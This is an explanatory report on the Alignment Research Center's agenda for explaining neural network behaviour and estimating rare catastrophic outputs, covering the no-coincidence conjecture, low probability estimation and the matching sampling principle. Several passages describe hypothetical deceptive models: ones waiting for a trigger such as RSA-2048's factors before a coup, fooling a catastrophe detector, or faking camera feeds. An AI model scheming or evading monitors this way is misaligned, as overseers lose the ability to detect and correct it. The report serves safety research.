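This is far too unlikely to happen by chance even once among all the circuits of this size. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits and is one of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits. Yet some circuits have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. ARC's idea is that every circuit with property P has some structure that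 explains why, even if that structure is less obvious than in this example.

The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π (an argument, here, and not the number) and meets two conditions:

1. For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.

2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

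The advice is a heuristic argument in whatever formal language V can read. ARC suspects the advice only needs to be about as long as the circuit's description.

The 99 per cent figure matters because if V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning roughly that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, and so does ARC. Anyone can show that a circuit lacks P by producing one input that breaks it, but showing that a circuit has P requires accounting for every relevant input. This is as hard as showing that an ordinary logic circuit never outputs 1. Given such a logic circuit, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone whenever the logic circuit outputs 1 and flips them all whenever it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has P exactly when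 the logic circuit never outputs 1.

The 99 per cent requirement allows V to wrongly accept some circuits, so V only has to spot structure that might give a circuit property P. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same calculation as before, its chance of having P is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept such circuits when they have P, so it will probably also accept the 63 per cent that don't. These mistakes are allowed because hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

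ARC arrived at this version after trying simpler ones:

| Setting | Surprising property | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs on three groups of n points | Far more triangles than expected | The principle is true here, but for an uninteresting reason |
| Circuits with n input bits and one output bit | The output is always 1 | Many deep random circuits have a constant output anyway, and V could succeed by testing a few inputs |
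| Circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits | The output is never all zeros | Testing a few inputs no longer works, but constant outputs are still common |
| Reversible circuits with 3n bits | P | ARC knows of none |

ARC proved the result in the first row, that a linear-time verifier can use advice to distinguish random graphs from graphs with vastly more triangles. A random graph with three groups of 10,000 points, and a 1 in 100 chance of an edge between any two points in different groups, should have about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC reports that Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are very hard to compute. ARC concluded that even these settings were too simple to test the principle.

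### Attempts to strengthen or refute it

ARC has some evidence from small reversible circuits. When its researchers randomly picked small circuits with property P, each had a very obvious structure that gave it the property. But ARC doesn't know whether this holds for larger circuits, and its belief that it does rests mostly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

The conjecture seems unlikely to be proved or disproved soon. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has property P purely by chance. A disproof would also be hard. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that if NP = coNP, then a suitable V exists. Proving that no such V exists would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem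 in computer science.

The same post describes an attempt to strengthen the conjecture by lowering V's error rate. Suppose V wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the circuits that lack P. A fast procedure converts each circuit into a second circuit that lacks P exactly when the first is one of these mistakes. V then tests both. A circuit that has P passes both tests, but a mistake gets through only if V makes another mistake on the second circuit. If a fixed share of the mistakes fail the second test, repeating the step can make the error rate arbitrarily low. With a share of 10 per cent, 22 rounds would reduce the errors about tenfold, though the advice may grow enormously in length.

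This argument depends on the assumption that a fixed share fails. The conversion might tend to produce circuits that look structured, in which case V would accept them too. The post's author considers the assumption reasonable and leans toward thinking the conjecture is false. One reply from ARC said there was no clear reason to believe the assumption. It also said the stronger version of the conjecture seemed plausible too, so deriving it from the original wouldn't count much against the original.

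A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* made a more basic objection, that most true statements in mathematics have no better explanation than "we checked it and it's true". This is close to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that often the only way to find out what a simple system will do is to run it. For example, if an arbitrary program that needs 15,000 bits to describe is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no reason why it hasn't stopped.

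Hilton answered that the principle doesn't cover such cases, because they aren't surprising enough. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it by luck, and nobody should expect a reason. The principle applies only when the probability of the pattern arising by luck is far below 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits used to pick out the case. ARC chose P to be this unlikely. Counting bits replaces Gowers's requirement that a statement be natural.

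The commenter also argued that any formal system for heuristic arguments will have blind spots like those Kurt Gödel found in proof systems, where some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton's reply deals with the arbitrary program but does not fully answer this objection. To answer it fully, ARC would have to show that no such statement is also an outrageous coincidence. However, the commenter gave no example of a circuit that has P and lacks a short explanation, and neither does *refuting NCP*, an undated set of personal notes by someone who expects the principle to hold for compressible systems but not in general. The notes describe several attempted constructions, including random logical formulas known to need very long proofs, but none produces a refutation.

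Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. He and his colleagues went through many famous theorems and conjectures and almost always found a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. The exception that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. So ARC more or less has to believe that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which Matolcsi calls an awkward belief on which to base an alignment agenda.

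### Searching while the model trains

The conjecture would guarantee only that good advice exists. V can check the advice quickly, but finding it could still take exponential time. For example, the obfuscated backdoor is easy to explain with the secret key, but finding that explanation without the key is infeasible.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (December 2022) calls the search for explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. ARC had some intuition for why it should be possible to formalise explanations and to check whether an explanation covers a new case, and it expected significant progress on both within six months. But it had no similarly simple account of why it should be possible to find explanations for a model's important behaviours.

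Christiano argued for optimism in 2026 on the grounds that explaining a phenomenon seems not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent finds the far more complex behaviour of neural networks, so it might also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. Christiano considers this second premise much riskier than the first, which he thinks is very likely true. The historical record may also be biased, because mathematicians choose what to work on partly by whether it looks explicable, while gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

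It isn't yet clear what to search for. Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, suggests that the best way to point out structure may be a kind of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A network with any strange property has a shorter description than a random one, because the property narrows down the possibilities. But the shortest description may be useless in practice. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. To learn anything about AlphaZero from this program, one would have to repeat the whole training run. Winer tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

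Matolcsi raises a practical problem with ARC's plan to build the explanation during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text and only later train it for particular tasks, so during the first stage nobody knows which later behaviour will matter for safety. ARC's answer is to explain why the model predicts text well, in enough detail to adapt the explanation later to any particular behaviour. Matolcsi grants that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities adapt in the same way, but he finds the prospect daunting. He adds that if a laboratory only gave further training to a model it had built years earlier, ARC would have missed the beginning of training and might have to ask the laboratory to retrain the model from scratch.

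When Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC was working on small networks with exactly defined tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The claim that a network agrees with the correct algorithm on, say, 85 per cent of a formally defined set of inputs is purely mathematical, so nothing in principle prevents a full explanation. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks doing different tasks of this sort. He worried most about what such tasks leave out.

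### Barack Obama and the value of a queen

If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election, the economy of 2008 and, ultimately, all of history, but the network contains only the fact that one word usually follows the other. The model learned this empirical regularity from data, and nothing inside the model explains it.

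An explanation has to take some facts of this kind as given, but Matolcsi worried about where to draw the line. If "Obama follows Barack" needs no explanation, someone could say the same of "the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to", which also held throughout the training data. A deceptive model could then escape detection because its good behavior would be taken as given. He thought this might be the central question of ARC's agenda, and noticed that ARC often postponed its hardest problems until it had an answer to this one.

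In the comments on his post, one ARC researcher came to agree that no realistic use of the research could avoid the question, because any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data. Another commenter suggested avoiding it by having a generative network produce the inputs from random numbers. Every input would then come from a formally defined process, and the model's behaviour on those inputs would be a mathematical fact. But the generative network must also learn from real data, so researchers would have to explain its regularities instead.

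ARC's position has since changed. In 2025 it expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This follows from the rules, but deriving it looked infeasible. A researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in 2026 that this approach had been "scary", because anyone who accepts the queen's value without explanation might as well accept that the model tells the truth.

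ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely computational. If losing its queen makes a chess model 96.2 per cent less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should be able to calculate this from how the two play, more accurately than by playing out many games. ARC accepts without explanation only facts about data from an unknown source.

Among those facts, ARC prefers the simplest set from which it can derive the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model's weights, while "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it requires describing the model. The second claim could in theory be a fact about the data, if whoever collected the data had discarded every case where the model would have misbehaved. But no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis when simpler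 facts, together with the model's own workings, explain the same behaviour.

Winer treats facts about the data differently from facts about the model because gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised nature that way. Researchers can therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as they never judge the model from samples. Relying on samples seems less safe when the data includes text written by other AI systems, or by people trying to manipulate a model.

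A small calculation shows how the two steps fit together. Suppose the inputs x follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the model computes x². One way to estimate the model's average output is to run it on 100 sampled inputs and average the results. Another is to use the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then work out the average of x² with algebra. If the true mean is 1, the expected squared error is 0.060 for the first method and 0.040 for the second. ARC has spent very little time on concrete methods for anything like the data that language models learn from.

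### Apples and the Moon

Matolcsi's next objection is that a search for good explanations might use up its computation before finding anything relevant to deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most standards, an explanation of the model's behaviour would be better if it derived both facts from gravity, so the search might end up rediscovering Newton's theory. That could take far more computation than training the model did.

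One can't simply limit the search to explanations of the model's reasoning and leave out its picture of the world, because the two are probably hard to separate and some facts about the world matter for safety, such as how likely the model is to come across the signal for a coup. The model's own psychology could also contain endless puzzles that it has never solved. Matolcsi concludes that the search would have to aim at what the AI itself understands. He doubts that this is a meaningful target, particularly for a small network that picks the second-largest number.

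ARC considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. A trusted but weaker model might reliably recognise catastrophic actions, given enough time to evaluate each one. Researchers would connect this slow detector to the model being studied and ask why the combination so rarely reports a catastrophe. They would then need to explain only the parts of the studied model that affect the detector's output. Matolcsi knew of no way to trace the output back to those parts, and thought the detector brought ARC hardly any closer to dividing the explanatory effort well.

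A more hopeful commenter pointed out that gradient descent already deals with the same problem. A language model memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but learns a general rule for falling fruit, without anyone deciding which facts to memorise and which to cover with a rule. A search for explanations could likewise take as given only what the model had in effect memorised in training. A deceptive model behaves well because of a plan, so the search could not take its good behaviour as given.

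A sceptic replied that gradient descent only has to make the model perform well, and it can do that while producing a schemer. The search for explanations has to uncover the scheming even if doing so neither helps explain the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler. It must also avoid wasting effort on anything else that doesn't affect performance. The sceptic saw no way to do both, and the comparison with gradient descent doesn't provide one.

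The 2026 reply replaces the idea of dividing the effort among explanations with a hypothetical family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the available computation. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that one explanation with roughly the same number of parameters will be enough for the estimator to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need up to n further bits of advice.

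Under this plan, π has to describe all the structure that the model learned, so nobody chooses which behaviours it should explain. Training builds π up along with the model. The many unimportant details go into m, because the estimator can spend longer on a question when it needs a more precise answer. If the plan works, it would answer the sceptic, since a complete account of the learned structure has to include a scheme. But the plan also requires much more than ARC wanted before. Even according to the reply, the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious, with the difficulty moved to its earlier steps.

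The motions of apples and the Moon are facts about the world, though, and the reply acknowledges that such facts still pose an allocation problem. ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn, ideally roughly the ones the model learned. It proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, because the model learned by reducing that loss. Such a search would be little more likely to discover gravity than the model was. Nobody has tried this on a real network, and ARC doesn't plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

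One advantage of the new position is that failure will be easier to recognise. When a method can't explain how a network plays chess or runs a program, ARC can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

### Tools, people and goals

A model's success often depends on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, Google or people it asks for help. A full explanation of its success would have to cover why the interpreter works, what is on the internet and how people behave. When Matolcsi was at ARC, its answer was that the explanation needed to include only as much about these things as the model knows. He never understood how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens. An explanation limited to the model's beliefs seems to show why the model expects to succeed rather than why it does.

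According to the 2026 reply, the aim is to explain the real success, and the explanation may include facts about the environment, such as "when I type a mathematical expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result". ARC would learn such facts from data, using the same flexible methods as machine learning, and judge them by how well they predict the intermediate steps of the model's work. The explanation could then use the calculator's accuracy without describing its circuits. ARC has given this problem less attention than the others, but the researcher expects that if ARC fails to solve it, ARC will probably have already failed to explain networks in a closed environment.

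Matolcsi's last objection concerns explanations that appeal to somebody's goals. He expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, even though he doesn't know where the food comes from. In a world full of agents, there is often no other concise way to explain events. But this kind of explanation would fail in the vault example, because "A very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will" is true both when the AI guards the diamond and when it fakes the picture. He never found out how much of an explanation could take this form.

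The new position seems to settle what an explanation must include about the AI itself. The AI's pursuit of a goal is a computation in its weights, so an explanation would have to include how it gets the cameras to show a diamond, not just that it wants them to. The shop's staff are part of the environment, and their reliability can count as a fact learned from data. The people an AI hires and the new AI systems it builds are difficult cases. They are also outside the model, but their actions depend on what it asked them to do, and their past reliability is poor evidence if it has asked them to fake the cameras. The 2026 reply leaves open how far an explanation may rely on such helpers doing what they were told.

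## Estimating rare failures and competing with sampling

An explanation of a model's behaviour could do more than reveal anomalies. It could also help an estimator calculate how often the model will do something catastrophic, even if nobody has ever seen it happen. Low probability estimation (LPE) means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to appear in samples. Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a test that gives 1 for the outputs in question and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate

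Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

If this probability is well above 1/n, running the model on n random inputs gives a good estimate. If it is far below 1/n, the count will almost always be zero, which doesn't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

### Training against a catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the training scheme that LPE would serve:

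1. Build a catastrophe detector C, a procedure that classifies a model's output as catastrophic or not. For example, several trusted language models could investigate each output at length.

2. Search for an input distribution D on which the detector reports catastrophes as often as possible.

3. At the same time, train the model to make that rate as low as possible.

This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The detector may be much slower than the model, so developers can't simply run it on every output once people are using the model.

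ARC sees two main difficulties. The first is that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. ARC hopes to solve this with MAD, by training the model to avoid both catastrophes and cases where the detector reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason. The second is that steps 2 and 3 both need the catastrophe rate, and sampling is far too slow if catastrophes are rare. LPE is meant to solve this.

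ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million runs, or 3 million in total. That is the bare minimum, because a million runs produce on average just one case of a one-in-a-million event. With a hundred times as many runs, or 300 million in total, each condition's probability could be estimated to within about 10 per cent. But this method works only if the conditions are independent. If the three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

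Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain why developers should care about behaviour that never occurs in training. A model may process far more inputs in use than it did in training, so even a tiny failure rate could lead to a catastrophe. The inputs may also change, for instance if people search for prompts that make the model misbehave. A deceptive model might even wait for signs that training is over before misbehaving. To detect such a model, researchers could choose a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, then estimate whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe on it. They would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that a harmless model could never meet it by accident. Hilton says in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that solving the formal problem would still leave open how to define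 the catastrophe.

### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton tested LPE on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) in eight styles, such as Python code, Spanish text and hexadecimal digits. The rare event was the model scoring one particular token as most likely to come next. For each model and style, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs but allowed each method only 65,536, so simple sampling would almost always have returned zero.

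They compared four methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | At each position, make tokens that raise the target's score more common, then correct for the change |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Change one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs where the target scores highly, then correct for the change |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then recombine parts from different inputs |
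| Gaussian logit difference | Fit a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculate how often the gap would close |

Importance sampling runs the model on inputs that make the rare event more likely. Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when its input starts with "xylophone", which happens one time in a million. If researchers make half of the inputs start with that word, they count each hit as two millionths of a hit. Half of the runs are hits, so the average is one millionth, which is the true probability.

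Quadratic logit decomposition relies on the presumption of independence. It splits the final activation for each input into two parts, a and b, chosen to be uncorrelated across the inputs. If they are also independent, any a could have occurred with any b. Combining every a with every b turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target.

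An estimate q of a true probability p received a penalty of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7.

Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the Gaussian method. The Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Gradient-based importance sampling did better than the random walk version on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Nobody would have such data for a real catastrophe, so the methods might do worse in practice.

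The result was disappointing for ARC, because the method closest to its own ideas performed worse than an established technique. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which isn't always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate a probability of zero, whereas treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

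This difference also matters for training, because training against an importance sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training on the failure-triggering inputs that the sampling finds. A method that works from activations could make a failure less likely even if nobody had found an input that causes it.

But such a method would need to handle dependence better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two parts in quadratic logit decomposition are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. This can bias the estimate unless the activations follow a joint bell curve. The 2024 tests were also far simpler than the real problem. The tokens in each input were independent, and the rare event was a single output token, which developers could block if they feared it. The failures that worry ARC would involve long outputs and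 actions in the world.

### Which inputs, and how accurate an estimate

The third post in Matolcsi's series, *Low Probability Estimation*, discusses problems that a better method would still face. One is that the estimate depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Assuming independence gives (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. That correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so the model may not contain it.

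According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. He finds this reasonable, but it makes him doubt that LPE could predict everyday misbehaviour, because that knowledge usually doesn't include how often something will trigger the misbehaviour.

This matters less if developers use the estimate only as a number to reduce in training. An attacker would propose distributions on which the estimated rate of catastrophe is high, and training would lower that estimate. Matolcsi thinks this could be promising, particularly with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But the attacker would have to describe a complex distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to identify a single input on which it would. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training might lower it without lowering the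 risk.

A deceptive model could choose a signal that such distributions almost never contain. In an example from Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. When computers become powerful enough to factor it, the model can confirm the answer by multiplication and start its coup. Any distribution developers build beforehand will give the right factors negligible probability, so training against even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would hardly affect the model's plan.

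ARC therefore wants the scheme to allow distributions that nobody can sample from, such as inputs that contain the correct factors. The estimator would then have to work from a description of the inputs, with no examples. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing this.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that LPE may be impossible. He imagines prompting ChatGPT with ten random English words and trying to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through countless stories, and he sees no way to estimate their total probability. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

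ARC again replied that it needs to know the probability only as well as the model does. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand what this meant. The model's knowledge could be the probability that a scheming model uses when it plans its coup. But extracting that number is the original ELK problem, and calculations about distributions don't seem relevant to it, because the number appears in the one case where the model makes its plan. The knowledge could also be implicit in the weights, but he never found an explanation of this that he could repeat.

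His example may be harder than ARC's real task, because a harmless model could write that sentence by accident. A strict definition of catastrophe would exclude such accidents, but the estimator would still need to account for every way a dangerous model might meet the definition.

### The matching sampling principle

Before 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no particular benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. In 2025 it adopted a standard, the matching sampling principle (MSP), that doesn't refer to what a model knows. The MSP is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can do at least as well as random sampling for the same computing time.

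The MSP concerns an architecture M with parameters θ, which turns two strings of bits, c and x, into a number. In the training scheme, M would combine the model with the catastrophe detector. For each c, the goal is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over random x. The MSP claims that every architecture has an estimator G and that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

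1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor:
O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).

2. On average over random c, its squared error is no greater than that of sampling 1/ε² inputs:
E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

3. G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs would take, and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 random samples.

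Without the string c, or "context", there would be only one quantity to estimate, and π could just contain the answer. The context is random, so the question varies. If c has 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions, too many for π to list the answers, so π has to describe structure that helps with most of them. ARC requires accuracy only on average because a context could itself be a complicated program, and π can't explain every program that someone might choose.

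ARC uses a circuit with 100 input bits to show why a mechanistic estimator might keep up with sampling. A simple heuristic argument predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, some structure must explain it. If several gates share inputs, for example, π can include this fact, and the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, π includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator checks the 1,024 combinations itself.

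This also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks because they contain much more structure.

Solving LPE requires those gains, because matching sampling isn't enough. If an event has probability p, sampling with n runs has an expected squared error of about p/n. A guess of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/n whenever p is below 1/n. An estimator can therefore match sampling's error while guessing zero for exactly the events that are too rare to sample. To solve LPE, ARC also needs to be right in predicting that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better on networks with a lot of structure.

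### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the MSP isn't yet a fully mathematical conjecture. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works by deduction, without assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

Suppose π contains only a simple argument that a network's average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which counts only the inputs it has checked. For inputs of 20 bits, that is about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, but the estimator can't return 1 without that explanation. Not generalizing from the 100 runs seems perverse for an ordinary network, but a deceptive model could also behave perfectly on 100 tests.

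Winer applies the same rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't extrapolate that correlation to other inputs. It may still choose at random which parts of a computation to examine, as long as it doesn't treat those parts as representative of the rest.

Winer describes the aim as breaking a network down into pieces that can't combine to deceive the people analysing it. Examining each neuron separately wouldn't be enough, because deception would depend on how the neurons interact. The pieces also need to be independent of one another.

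### Explaining a model while it trains

ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the MSP, which makes precise its premise that finding an explanation takes about as much computation as training. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data, into parameters T(s). For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over both s and c. If E took exactly as long as T, producing a model with an explanation would take twice as much computation as producing the model alone, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

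The estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation, which ARC thinks is acceptable because the error bound already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. Some facts also have no short reason that an estimator could check. For example, T might try many random sets of parameters and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can observe and report this, but can't give a short reason for it. However, a guarantee that holds on average still allows large errors in a few training runs.

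Winer's account, the newest post on the Alignment Research Center's blog, puts these ideas together in a pipeline for aligning a powerful AI:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights.

2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.

3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs that the model will receive, and use it to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe.

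4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

No step in the pipeline requires an example of the model behaving catastrophically. But most of ARC's progress has been on estimators for networks with no learned structure, where the first two steps aren't needed. The pipeline also requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or the resulting state of the world, by how good they are. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The function would have to distinguish making the world better from persuading people that it is better.

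### Networks with random weights

ARC started with problems with no learned structure, so π can be empty. One was to estimate how often a random direction in space lies within 90 degrees of every direction on a random list. ARC's method goes through the list one direction at a time and updates a polynomial that approximates the answer. In 2025 ARC reported that the method competed with sampling in theory and in practice. ARC also extended it to related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

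The most detailed results are for wide networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, each n neurons wide. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also normally distributed. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights. ARC's algorithms do this by cumulant propagation, without running the network on any input.

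To achieve a mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's researchers prove that their best algorithm needs at most O(n/ε²), which makes it faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n² when the network gets wider. It guarantees an advantage only once the network is wide enough, so the researchers also measured performance at a width of 256:

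| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of around 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of around 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when they track cumulants up to the fourth order |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise the code.

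The advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a value in a four-layer network exceeds 3, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. ARC's algorithm had a relative error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that. It did better than all the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer, or about 1 in 57 million. LPE needs this kind of advantage, though the networks tested here were untrained.

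The researchers also trained a small network to imitate a larger one by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the algorithm's guarantees apply only to random networks and the small network became less random as it learned.

ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests, have opened the estimation problem to the public in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that receives a random network's weights and must estimate its average outputs within a limited number of operations. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's two phases differ as follows:

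| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | About 2.2 × 10¹² |

In both phases, the limit allows about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* adds that only the error on the final layer counts towards the score, and that entrants may use language models.

Phase 2 should suit ARC's own methods better. The researchers conjecture that the error of their algorithms depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and is 1/64 in Phase 2, which matches the four-layer networks where the algorithms did well. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and a limited search found no final results. Even an excellent winning program would not show whether the same approach works on trained networks.

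### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The "inductive step" would update the estimator's advice each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

With random weights, the estimator only needs to track the lowest-order cumulants. Training can make specific higher-order cumulants much more important, and the estimator would need advice about which of them to track. ARC has suggested that this advice could describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained network's weights look like a random draw. But ARC doesn't think this works exactly as stated. For example, a network could start by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse,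 and the estimator might then need a description of the scrambled result.

In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Here π supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believed it could learn these coefficients during training but was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the average output from them.

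The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Three of them show how quickly the problem becomes hard:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands the network |
|---|---|---|---|
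| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully, with an estimate that roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly, with no estimate that matches sampling |

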